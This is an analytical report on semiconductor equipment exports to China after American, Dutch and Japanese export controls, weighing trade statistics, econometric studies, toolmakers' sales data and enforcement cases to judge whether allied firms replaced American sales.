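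The comparison across machine types partly supports Allen. Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in cleaning and resist removal, which are easier. If controls were the main driver, these companies should have advanced furthest in lithography, where the restrictions are tightest. But difficulty affects progress so strongly that this comparison cannot rule out that controls helped Chinese tools within each type. For etching, the Reuters account of SMIC's change of mind is direct evidence that they did, though it relies on a single former employee. The controls probably led chipmakers to adopt Chinese tools sooner where those tools were already nearly good enough, and had much less effect elsewhere.

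Immersion scanners are now moving from the second group towards the first, so Dassen's warning is more credible than it would have been in 2020. If ASML could no longer sell them to China, SMIC would have to use Aishengna's machines in real production, which would give Aishengna the experience that SMEE never got. SMIC would also have to expand using perhaps 20 unproven scanners a year, plus whatever it had stockpiled.

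## What customs and trade statistics show

China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4% more than in 2024 and almost five times as much as a decade earlier, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025*. The American controls had by then been in place for three years, since October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese controls for two. The record may reflect allied firms replacing American ones, but Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling tools and building plants for mature chips, which the controls mostly allow. Distinguishing between these explanations requires attention to what the figures count.

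### How a machine enters the statistics

Customs authorities classify goods by Harmonized System (HS) codes, whose first six digits are the same in every country. Heading 8486 covers machines for making semiconductors. Within it, code 848620 covers machines that make chips, 848610 machines that make blank wafers, and 848690 parts and accessories. Many wafer inspection tools, a speciality of the American company KLA, fall under a code outside the heading, 903141, so counting only heading 8486 misses some American sales.

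Countries can divide the codes further. China splits 848620 into ten, with separate codes for heat treatment, several kinds of deposition and etching, ion implanters and two groups of lithography machines. Japan puts all of these in one code. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi point out in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* that even the Chinese codes are much broader than the export rules. For example, Japan controls only certain deposition machines, which share codes with uncontrolled ones. The codes also don't distinguish machines by overlay, so the data don't separate ASML's newest immersion scanners from its older ones.

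Import statistics credit a machine to the country it came from, whatever the seller's nationality. An inspection tool that the American company KLA makes in Singapore counts as Singaporean, and an ASML scanner counts as Dutch even though its light source comes from California.

Comparing the importer's records with the exporter's is a useful check, but the two rarely match exactly. Exporters usually report a price before freight and insurance, while importers include both. Some goods also reach China through Hong Kong. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, counts Hong Kong and mainland China as one destination because over 90% of the American goods that Hong Kong re-exports go to the mainland.

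Trade values can also hide opposite changes in price and quantity. Hayakawa estimates that after the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, the number of American chipmaking machines going to China rose by 88% and their average price fell by 44%, so their total value barely changed. Chinese fabs had probably switched to cheaper tools for older chips.

Monthly figures are especially unreliable for lithography. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a republished Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data, puts imports from the Netherlands at $35 billion for 2020–2025, or about $490 million a month. A single immersion scanner costs close to $90 million, so one delivery adds about 18% to an average month's imports.

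The trade figures for October 2022, the month of the new American rules, are weak evidence that Dutch suppliers immediately replaced American ones. China's equipment imports fell to $2.4 billion that month, the lowest in more than two years, while shipments from the Netherlands doubled, as Daily Maverick (2022) reported from a Bloomberg analysis. But scanners take many months to build, so ASML must have had the orders before the rules, and Chinese purchases had fallen in seven of the year's first ten months. After adjusting for wider trends in trade, Hayakawa finds that Dutch exports to China in the fourth quarter of 2022 were below their September level.

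### Imports by year and source

Japan is China's largest foreign source of chipmaking equipment, followed by the Netherlands. China imported $47.1 billion of this equipment in 2024, 30% of it from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025).

The increase came mostly in one burst. Imports reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, up 80% from a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*. October 2022 was a very weak month, and the count includes tools for flat-panel displays. Even so, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, found that imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. Growth eased during 2024, and since then imports have stayed near their peak.

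| Chinese imports from | Period | Value | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | October 2022 | $2.4bn | | Daily Maverick |
| All countries | October 2023 | $4.3bn | +80% | Evertiq |
| All countries | 2024 | $47.1bn | | TrendForce |
| All countries | 2025 | $51.1bn | +4% | Silverado |
| Japan | 2024 | $14.3bn | | TrendForce |
| Japan | First half of 2025 | $6.4bn | −2.9% | TrendForce |
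| Singapore | 2025 | $5.7bn | +17% | KrASIA |
| Malaysia | 2025 | $3.4bn | more than doubled | KrASIA |
| United States | 2025 | about $2bn | −34% | KrASIA |
| Japan | 2020–2025 | over $42bn | | KrASIA |
| Netherlands | 2020–2025 | $35bn | | KrASIA |

These rows do not all cover the same goods. Silverado puts the United States' share of China's imports at 9% in 2025, down from 23% in 2016. Nine percent of $51.1 billion is $4.6 billion, more than twice KrASIA's figure.

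The figures for Japan also conflict. If Japan supplied $14.3 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025, only about $15 billion of Nikkei Asia's six-year total is left for 2020–2023, or less than $4 billion a year. But Hayakawa and colleagues, using Japan's own statistics, report $5.8 billion of exports to China and Hong Kong in 2022 under code 848620 alone. The Nikkei Asia analysis therefore probably covers fewer codes than the others, so its totals for Japan and the Netherlands are better read as minimums.

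Growth rates are reliable only when both totals come from the same series. Comparing TrendForce's total for 2024 with Silverado's for 2025 would suggest growth of 9%, while Silverado's own comparison gives 4%. *China Import Data for Semiconductor Manufacturing Machines Under HS Code 8486*, from the trade-data vendor TradeInt, gives a third total, $49.7 billion for 2025.

The industry association SEMI measures equipment spending rather than imports, and puts China's spending at $49.3 billion in 2025, 0.5% less than in 2024. Spending should exceed imports, since Chinese fabs also buy from Chinese makers, but SEMI's figure does not exceed the customs total. This suggests that the customs totals include goods SEMI leaves out, or that SEMI misses some domestic sales. Subtracting imports from SEMI's spending figure would therefore be a poor way to estimate the localization rate.

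Exporters' records show the same timing as the Chinese records. Bonnet and colleagues, using the United Nations trade database, find that the European Union's equipment exports to China climbed steeply from early 2023. American exports to China dipped after October 2022 and recovered modestly from the second half of 2023. Both regions' exports to the rest of the world had begun to fall in late 2022, so the European increase was specific to China. Hayakawa dates the jump in Dutch exports to May 2023, after the Dutch and Japanese governments had announced their controls but before they began enforcing them.

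### American machines from Singapore and Malaysia

China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by about $1 billion in 2025, while those from Singapore and Malaysia together rose by at least $2.5 billion. Much of the Southeast Asian equipment is made by American companies, so these figures do not show that Asian toolmakers took over American business. Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore, and Lam Research is expanding in Malaysia. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that this expansion was the main reason for the rise.

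For CSIS, Allen calculated the ratio of American toolmakers' equipment sales in China to equipment exports there from the United States, which indicates how far supply had shifted away from American soil. The ratio, which excludes services and products unrelated to chipmaking, rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so most of the increase came after 2020. If the sales and export figures were perfectly comparable, exports from the United States would have accounted for 91% of these sales in 2016, 67% in 2020 and 32% in 2024.

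The figures are not perfectly comparable. The export figure includes machines from any company with a factory in the United States. A company may also ship half-finished equipment from California to Singapore and complete it there, so the customs data would understate the American contribution. But these problems are unlikely to explain a near-tripling.

Export controls contributed to the shift. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that a new Commerce Department rule would affect tools from its California plant. He believed the rule did not cover KLA's plants in Israel and Singapore. There were other reasons too. Shi says Lam needed more capacity than its American plants could provide. China's retaliatory tariffs on most machinery from the United States also give companies a reason to ship from elsewhere.

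By 2025 the gap was wider. The three companies earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. That is more than nine times the direct imports from the United States given in the KrASIA article, or about four times the amount that Silverado's share implies. Neither multiple is directly comparable with Allen's series, because the $19 billion includes services and the financial years differ from the calendar year. Even with all imports from Singapore and Malaysia added to those from the United States, the total is only $11 billion. Services, inspection tools and factories in other countries could account for much of the difference.

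An etcher that Lam ships to China from Malaysia is sold by an American company, so it does not count as allied re-supply. The rise in shipments from Southeast Asia is evidence that American companies kept customers in China, and it reduces the unmet demand that Tokyo Electron or any other supplier could have filled.

### Comparing exports before and after the controls

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the October 2022 rules by comparing controlled equipment with goods that the rules left alone. Bonnet and colleagues have the longest data, monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They sort 32 product codes into those that American controls targeted and those they did not. Five of the 17 equipment codes are in the first group. They then estimate

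expected exports = exp(β × After × China × Targeted + fixed effects).

The first three variables each equal 1 or 0, so β applies only to targeted goods sent to China after a control starts. The fixed effects control for anything specific to an exporter's trade in one product with one destination, to its output of a product in a given month, and to its overall trade with a destination in that month. β therefore measures the extra change in exports of targeted goods to China, relative to other goods sent to China and to the same goods sent elsewhere.

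Equipment exports from the six economies other than the United States rose by 66% (β = 0.508; exp(0.508) = 1.66), with a 95% range of roughly 38% to 100%. This is an estimated increase of $11.45 billion a year. Exports rose by 139% from the European Union, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan. Taiwan's fell by 38%, and the changes for South Korea and Malaysia were not statistically significant.

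The same method shows no significant change in American equipment exports. The estimate is a 19% increase, with a 95% range from a 5% fall to a 49% rise. This weakens the case that the allied increase was backfill, because if American exports did not fall, allied firms had no lost shipments to replace. American exports might have grown without the controls, but the comparison with other goods and destinations is meant to account for that.

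A boom in Chinese demand would explain both results. The method cannot separate such a boom from the controls, because adjusting for Chinese demand for each product in each month would also remove the effect being measured. The paper partly addresses this problem by adjusting for Chinese demand in broader product groups, which cuts the allied increase from 66% to 37%. The equipment codes in the sample also include vacuum pumps, fans and filters, which have many uses outside chipmaking and are therefore a weak guide to how scanner sales would have developed.

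The timing also fits stockpiling. The increase in allied supply was small at first and grew markedly after about eight months. For the October 2022 rules, that growth came in mid-2023, when Chinese fabs were rushing to buy equipment before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. Bonnet and colleagues accept that fear of further controls contributed to the increase. A fab that buys a Dutch scanner early for that reason is responding to export controls, but it is not replacing an American machine.

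Two of the largest national estimates are especially hard to interpret as backfill. Much of the European increase presumably reflects ASML's scanners, which have no American competitor. The study counts Singapore as a foreign competitor, but Applied and KLA manufacture there, so part of Singapore's increase is probably sales by American companies.

#### Why another study finds the opposite

Hayakawa found that American equipment exports to China fell by 63% after October 2022. The study covers 36 exporting countries up to September 2023. It allows for China's demand for each product in each month, so in effect it compares American sellers with other sellers to the same market.

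Suppose, with invented numbers, that American firms export $100 million of tools to China both before and after a control, while other suppliers' exports grow from $200 million to $500 million. American exports have not changed, but relative to the other suppliers' exports they have fallen by 60%, from a half to a fifth. Bonnet and colleagues' method is closer to measuring the change in American exports alone, while Hayakawa's is closer to measuring the change relative to other suppliers. Their results are therefore less contradictory than they look, although the different periods and statistical methods matter too.

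Hayakawa did not find that allied exporters gained from the American rules of October 2022. Japanese exports showed no significant change. Dutch exports fell by 61%, excluding the effect of a rush of purchases from April 2023 that nearly quadrupled them. Hayakawa suggests that Dutch machines contain more American technology than Japanese ones and so more often need an American licence. The average price of Dutch machines fell while the number exported changed little, which would fit a loss of the most advanced sales. But the estimate rests on only the six months between the American rules and the rush, and ASML ships so few scanners that a handful could affect the result.

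The third study, by Hayakawa and colleagues, looks at Japan's own controls of July 2023. It compares Japan's exports to China with its exports to 42 countries that face easier licensing, and compares chipmaking equipment with similar machinery that Japan did not restrict. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 21% after the announcement and by 75% after the controls took effect. Licensing rules do not make Japanese machines more attractive, so the increase must have had another cause, most likely Chinese demand for tools outside the controls. The same demand could account for much of what Bonnet and colleagues attribute to American rules.

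China's more detailed customs codes show that imports from Japan of step-and-repeat aligners, a type of lithography machine, rose about fivefold after July 2023. The authors think these were older models for making power chips for electric cars. Imports of physical vapour deposition tools from Japan fell by 65%, so the controls may have reduced some sales even as the total grew. But the data end in December 2023, only five months after the rule took effect.

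The table compares the three studies' estimates for equipment exports to China after the American rules. The first row also covers the American tightening of November 2023.

| Study | Data end | United States | Netherlands or EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet and colleagues | August 2024 | No significant change | +139% (EU) | +65% |
| Hayakawa | September 2023 | −63% | −61% (Netherlands), apart from the 2023 rush | No significant change |
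| Hayakawa and colleagues | December 2023 | No consistent change | Fell in two of three versions (Netherlands) | +30% in one of three versions using Japanese data; no significant change in Chinese data |

Japan is the best test of backfill because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied and Lam. Estimates for Japan range from zero to 65%, and the highest comes from the study least able to separate replacement of American sales from Chinese demand. None of the three studies yields a usable offset ratio, meaning the share of lost American sales that allied firms replaced. Bonnet and colleagues find large gains for allied firms but no measurable loss for American firms, while Hayakawa finds heavy American losses but no Dutch or Japanese gains. Some Japanese backfill probably took place, but the amount cannot be measured from the trade data.

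### Buyers, factories and warehouses

Published customs totals are not broken down by buyer. A Japanese etching machine for a Samsung plant in China counts the same as one for SMIC, although Samsung's factories there face different American rules. The totals also exclude anything that happens after a machine clears customs, including legal and illegal resales between Chinese companies.

Customs data also don't show how imported parts are used. Code 848690 covers both spare parts for old machines in fabs and components for new Chinese machines. The second use matters more for re-supply, because American rules block shipments to most Chinese toolmakers. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that "there are many parts that Europe and Japan can backfill". His claim is plausible, but a rise in parts imports from Japan would not confirm it unless the importers were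 known.

Trade data also don't record which chip generation a machine will be used to make. An etcher for a 28-nanometre line and one for a 14-nanometre line have the same code, origin and price, though only the second sale could be backfill. The data would also do little to show whether ASML had resumed its stopped sales. If the Dutch government again licensed the NXT:2050i for China, the machines would enter under the same code as older scanners. The average price might rise, but it would also rise if Chinese fabs bought fewer cheap scanners.

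An imported machine may not be making chips. In August 2024 a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years, according to CSIS. Some may never run as complete tools. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

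## What the equipment makers' sales records show

Toolmakers know which fab bought each machine. For its 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP used sales figures from the five leading toolmakers to work out how much they sold to Chinese companies on American restriction lists. If backfill is happening on a large scale, it would most likely show up in these figures.

### China revenue in 2024

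The committee asked for data on financial years 2022 to 2024 and the first months of 2025. All five companies cooperated during the eleven-month investigation, and the committee let each respond to its findings. It published totals and percentages but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot redo the calculations. It did not investigate whether any sale was illegal.

Together the five companies earned $38 billion in China in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. That was 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, lists the share of each company's revenue that came from China, and McGuire gives approximate amounts. The table's last column covers sales to buyers that were on an American list at the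 time.

| Company | China's share of revenue, 2024 | China revenue, 2024 | Sales to buyers already restricted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% | over $11.5bn | $2.98bn |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | over $5.5bn | $1.23bn |
| Applied Materials | 36% | | |
| Lam Research | 42% | | |
| KLA | 41% | | |
| The three American companies together | | over $20bn | $0.79bn |

State-owned companies account for all of the growth since 2022. The five toolmakers' sales to them rose from $9.5 billion to $26.2 billion, while sales to all other buyers in China fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion. State-owned fabs can more easily pay for machines before they need them, so this pattern is consistent with stockpiling, but government-funded expansion would also produce it.

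The companies' years do not line up exactly. Tokyo Electron's financial year ends in March, so its "2024" probably ran from April 2023 to March 2024, while ASML's was the calendar year. If so, Tokyo Electron's "2022" ended six months before the American rules of October 2022, while ASML's included their first few months. The committee converted euros and yen at one fixed rate for all years, so currency swings do not distort the growth rates. Tokyo Electron is the only Japanese company in the data, so if SCREEN, for example, sold a cleaning machine to a fab that had lost its American supplier, the sale would not appear.

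### Which buyers count as restricted

The committee counts a company as restricted if it, or a known parent or affiliate, is on any of three American lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment by Americans, and a Defense Department list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. American firms may therefore still have been allowed to sell to a company counted as restricted. CXMT, for example, is on the Defense Department's list but not the Entity List, although the American rules on advanced production apply to it.

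Toolmakers could often get licences to sell even to companies on the Entity List. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Another toolmaker applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied 5. The committee believes these licences were probably for less advanced equipment. An allied sale to SMIC is therefore backfill only if BIS would have denied an American company a licence for it.

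The dates of listing matter as much as the names. Five restricted companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every one of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024:

- SMIC's Beijing operation, with SMIC on the Entity List since December 2020
- YMTC, listed in December 2022
- SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, all listed in December 2024

Allied sales to the last three were therefore mostly ordinary competition until the very end of the period.

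### Why sales to restricted buyers tripled

ASML and Tokyo Electron sold $4.2 billion of equipment in 2024 to buyers that were already restricted, more than three times as much as in 2022. American sales to such buyers fell by 56%, from about $1.8 billion to $786 million. The allied gain of at least $2.8 billion is nearly three times the American loss of $1 billion, so backfill of lost American sales cannot explain most of the gain unless American sales would otherwise have grown very fast.

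In testimony to Congress, McGuire said that these allied sales more than tripled while the two companies' total revenue from China grew by only 50%. This misreads the committee's finding, which was that restricted buyers' share of the two companies' China revenue grew by 50%. Sales to restricted buyers equal total China revenue multiplied by that share, so if those sales tripled while the share grew by half, total China revenue must have doubled (2 × 1.5 = 3).

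After the correction, restricted buyers' share of ASML and Tokyo Electron's China revenue rose from about 16% in 2022 to about 25% in 2024. If the share had stayed at 16%, the two companies would still have sold these buyers about $2.8 billion of equipment in 2024, because China was buying twice as much. The shift towards restricted buyers accounts for the other $1.4 billion, or a third of restricted buyers' 2024 purchases from the two companies.

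Some of that $1.4 billion may come from the lists getting longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ASML sells YMTC $300 million of equipment every year. The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so almost none of these sales count as restricted in 2022, but all of them do in 2023. Sales to restricted buyers therefore rise by nearly $300 million, even though ASML has sold nothing extra.

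#### The same buyers in every year

A fixed list of buyers avoids this problem. The committee also calculated sales to every company that was restricted as of February 2025, whether or not it was restricted when it bought the equipment. It left out Applied Materials, whose data used an earlier cut-off date and did not include affiliates. (The same weakness affects Applied's part of the $786 million.)

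| Share of worldwide revenue, 2024 | Companies restricted by February 2025 | Companies already restricted at the time of sale |
|---|---|---|
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 19% | 9% |
| Two American companies (Lam and KLA) | 20% | 2% |

The American pair, Lam and KLA, depended on the same group of Chinese companies about as much as the allied pair, ASML and Tokyo Electron. But Lam and KLA made nine-tenths of these sales to companies that the United States had not yet restricted, while ASML and Tokyo Electron made nearly half of theirs to companies it had already restricted. This is good evidence that the restrictions hold back American sellers much more than allied ones. It is weaker evidence that allied firms took the American firms' orders, since ASML and Tokyo Electron may just have kept supplying their existing customers.

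The growth in each side's sales to this fixed group would be more informative. The four companies' combined sales to the group more than doubled over the two years. In a footnote, the committee reports that American sales to already-restricted buyers grew by 16% and those to the fixed group fell, which contradicts the main text. It probably swapped the two definitions there, because the figures in the main text agree with each other. If so, American sales to the fixed group grew by 16%, and ASML's and Tokyo Electron's must have more than doubled. Allied firms therefore gained share among these buyers, and not just because the lists grew.

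#### ASML's part and Tokyo Electron's

ASML made about 70% of the allied sales to already-restricted buyers in 2024. It has no American competitor outside some smaller product lines, such as inspection, so most of its gain did not replace sales that American companies would have made.

That leaves Tokyo Electron, which had $1.23 billion of sales to already-restricted buyers, slightly more than the $1 billion that American firms lost. But only the increase since 2022 could be backfill, and the committee did not publish Tokyo Electron's 2022 figure. The increase must be smaller than $1.23 billion, and some of it presumably reflects growth in the Chinese market and longer lists of restricted buyers.

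The most suggestive case is Pengxinwei, a chipmaker in Huawei's network that the US added to the Entity List in December 2022. It was a top-30 Chinese customer of both ASML and Tokyo Electron, but not of any of the American companies. Some of its orders from Tokyo Electron may well have been for etching or deposition machines that Lam or Applied would have competed to supply. The committee did not disclose what Pengxinwei bought, how much it spent or when.

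### Lam's new customers and the dip in early 2025

Lam Research's sales to already-restricted buyers fell by about $900 million between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, dropping from 29% of its China revenue to 7%. Over the same period, its sales to the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales from listed fabs to substitutes that the United States had not yet listed. Such sales could be legal, and the committee does not accuse Lam of breaking any rule.

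Tokyo Electron's sales moved in the same direction over those years, though by much less. The share of its China revenue from already-restricted buyers fell from 24.6% to 21.3%, while the fixed group's share rose from 47.2% to 51.3%. American listings did not generally stop Tokyo Electron from selling, so it had little reason to steer sales towards unlisted fabs. New Chinese fabs were probably buying more equipment from every supplier, which may explain part of Lam's shift too. Either way, a fab that could still buy from Lam did not need Tokyo Electron as a replacement.

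ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers then appear to have fallen slightly in early 2025. The committee had data only up to March or April. When it scaled these up to a full year, sales were lower than in 2024 but still higher than in 2022. The fall is more notable because the 2025 figures include purchases by SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which had just been added to the Entity List.

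The committee offers three possible reasons: a pause while the companies adjusted to the new listings, a delay of sales until later in the year, or a lasting change. ASML's overall figures fit a delay, at least in part. China provided 24% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that China's share of ASML's system sales, which exclude services, rose from 27% in the second quarter to 42% in the third. ASML's sales to restricted buyers may have fallen and recovered along with its other Chinese business.

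McGuire treats the early-2025 figures as a sign that the December 2024 US extraterritorial rule worked, and says American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs. But the passage he cites from the committee's report is about ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose home countries are exempt from that rule.

### How many scanners China bought

China bought 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, compared with 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. The committee published China's share of ASML's unit sales:

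| China's share of units sold by ASML | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Neither source gives a count for 2023, but it can be estimated. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. That total must cover only immersion scanners, because ASML sold China nearly 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. Subtracting the 90 scanners from 2024 and the 30–40 from 2021 and 2022 combined leaves 50–60 for 2023. The committee's 45% gives a similar number if ASML sold about as many immersion scanners worldwide in 2023 as in 2024.

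Most of the scanners bought in 2024 were an older type. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because of the Dutch restrictions. The record number of scanners therefore came from Chinese fabs buying large numbers of the best model they could still get, not from a resumption of the sales that the Dutch government had stopped.

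Chinese companies bought these machines officially to make mature chips, but the committee worries that they will use them to make 7-nanometre chips. If a mature-chip fab passed its scanner on to a listed fab, ASML's accounts would still show an ordinary sale.

In 2024, ASML sold 59% of its lithography machines to China but earned only 36% of its revenue there, because the EUV machines it sells elsewhere cost far more.

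### China revenue since 2024

ASML's sales to China have fallen much less than China's share of its total sales, because the total has grown quickly. In July, and again in October, ASML (2026) kept its forecast that China would account for about 20% of its 2026 sales, as Zhang reported. Total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and ASML now expects €44–45 billion for the year, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

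Twenty percent of that is about €9 billion, compared with ASML's 2024 China revenue of a little over €10 billion at the committee's exchange rate. China's share has dropped by more than two-fifths, from 36% to 20%, but revenue from China has dropped by only about an eighth. The true fall could be somewhat larger or smaller because "about 20%" is a rounded figure. Still, €9 billion is more than ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned in China in 2022, which was at most about $8.5 billion if their China revenue has since doubled.

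Growth elsewhere explains most of the change in share. ASML's system sales were €6.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q2 2026 Pre recorded earnings summary* (2026). South Korea was ASML's largest market that quarter, with 43% of sales (Quartz, 2026). If that percentage refers to system sales, Korean customers bought about €2.8 billion of machines.

Quarterly shares also swing too much to show a trend on their own. China's share of ASML's system sales was 47% in the third quarter of 2024, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025), before it dipped and rebounded in 2025. A few dozen scanner deliveries can cause swings of that size, so a single high quarter is poor evidence that ASML has started selling something new to China.

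The American companies' China revenue has also fallen slightly, from more than $20 billion in 2024, according to McGuire, to nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years, according to Nikkei Asia's analysis. Neither these figures nor ASML's suggest that allied sales have surged since 2024 to fill a gap left by American firms.

### Stockpiling, old orders or backfill

In the CSIS paper, Allen attributes the toolmakers' growth in China to stockpiling. From 2022, the United States said it would update its controls every year, which gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy early. Allen compares this buying to Huawei's earlier purchase of several years' supply of American chips, but has no count of machines in storage.

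ASML's Dassen told investors in October 2025 that the company had seen "a very high cycle in China" and expected a return to "more reasonable business", the Taipei Times reported. That would fit stockpiling, but Dassen dismissed concerns about it, according to the financial news site Parameter. He had some incentive to dismiss them, because investors would expect sales to slump once a stockpile was complete.

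The toolmakers gave the committee a different explanation. They said that some customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, so they filled backlogged orders that China had placed in 2021 and 2022. The scanner figures support this account. If 15–20 machines were 26% of ASML's immersion sales in 2022, customers outside China bought roughly 43–57 that year, compared with only about 39 in 2024. China accounted for all the growth in ASML's immersion sales while demand elsewhere was weak. But old orders cannot explain why Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

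Each explanation would leave different traces in the companies' records:

| Explanation | When the fab ordered | Which machines | Which sellers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfill | After American firms could no longer sell to it | Types that American firms also make | Allied firms |
| Stockpiling | Before an expected rule | Types the rule might cover, many of them stored | All firms still allowed to sell |
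| Old orders | 2021–2022 | Types that customers elsewhere were buying less of | All firms with unfilled Chinese orders |
| New factories | When the fab was nearly ready for equipment | The full range, installed promptly | All firms still allowed to sell |

The published totals are mostly evidence against backfill as the main cause of the growth in allied sales to China. American firms' China revenue also grew between 2022 and 2024, by up to about 45%, so China was buying more from both American and allied firms. Much of the allied growth was in scanners, which American firms do not make. ASML sold China more of both its older dry machines and its immersion scanners.

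The totals are less useful for telling stockpiling from expansion. If Chinese fabs had mostly bought machines early, ASML's China sales should have dropped sharply by 2026, but they have fallen by only about an eighth. According to Zhang, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that demand in China remained strong because companies there were still building fabs. But the MATCH Act gives Chinese fabs a new reason to buy early, so the stockpiling may not be over.

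The toolmakers could settle much of this with records they already have. They know each machine's type, buyer, order date and shipping date, and their engineers usually know when it started running. Counting the machines that Chinese fabs had received but not installed would show how large the stockpile was.

The best test of backfill would compare Tokyo Electron's sales of etching and deposition machines to YMTC before and after American suppliers withdrew in late 2022. It would also check whether those sales rose more than Tokyo Electron's sales to similar fabs that could still buy from Lam. Lam's and Applied's earlier sales to YMTC would show how much business Tokyo Electron could have taken over. The committee had sales data from all three companies but published only combined totals.

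## Evidence of indirect and prohibited supply

A supply channel is confirmed when good evidence shows that particular goods from an identified supplier reached a buyer that a control was meant to stop from getting them, or a buyer that American firms could not serve. Many reports about Chinese chipmaking show only part of this, such as a buyer's ties to a listed company. The table ranks the kinds of proof from strongest to weakest.

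| Kind of proof | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding by a court or regulator | Who supplied what to whom, and whether it broke a rule | Covers one case; the standard of proof varies |
| Company records | Goods, dates, prices and buyers | Rarely public; may not follow a machine after delivery |
| Physical examination of a chip or machine | That a machine is at a site, or that a fab can make a certain chip | Often leaves open who supplied the machine, and when |
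| Named witness | How a channel works | May be secondhand or serve a policy aim |
| Anonymous press report | That someone alleges it | Outsiders cannot judge the evidence or the motive |
| Inference from trade data | That the totals fit the claim | Other explanations usually fit too |

The order is a rule of thumb, since a detailed witness account can be worth more than a brief official finding. Several articles based on one report count as one report.

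### Three enforcement cases

In the best-documented case, the American company Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC without a licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118 million, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each. The evidence includes Applied's admission of the conduct and internal company messages quoted by BIS, which are the two strongest kinds of proof.

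Until September 2020, Applied could send SMIC most of its tools without a licence. BIS then told the company by letter that it needed one, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied continued to build the machines partly in Massachusetts, but finished and tested them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC from there. Its trade-compliance staff believed the Korean work made the machines foreign under substantial transformation, a customs-law test in which enough work in another country changes a product's origin. BIS answered that export law contains no such test. It considered the machines still American because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there.

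Accounts differ on how deliberate the violations were. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), a law firm's advisory, refers to evidence of "active evasion", while the order attributes them to a misunderstanding of the law. Each description fits part of the record. Applied planned the new route because it expected restrictions, and the day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. But the company also had a legal theory for the route and was applying for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly.

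Reuters revealed the investigation in 2023, its reporters Freifeld and Ward wrote when the case ended. Applied told them that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own inquiries without action. BIS (2026) described the penalty, twice the value of the goods, as the legal maximum and the second-highest it had ever imposed. Applied could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to pay or to complete two audits.

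Applied had estimated that losing SMIC's implanter orders would cost it $112–150 million a year. The completed shipments were worth about $100 million a year, so the Korean route probably saved much of that business. The machines may also have mattered more to SMIC than their price suggests, because SMIC's managers described implanters as the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing fabs. But BIS was approving many licences for SMIC at the time and might have allowed some of these sales if Applied had waited.

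Both the seller and the goods were American, so this is not a case of allied re-supply, but Applied's messages are still useful evidence about backfill. In January 2021 a manager warned that "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door", and BIS found that Applied expected that foreign rivals could supply most of what it sold to SMIC. The manager was pressing for faster shipments and had reason to exaggerate the competition, and the warning doesn't show that rivals sold SMIC anything. But each implanter that Applied sent through Korea was one that SMIC did not have to buy from a rival.

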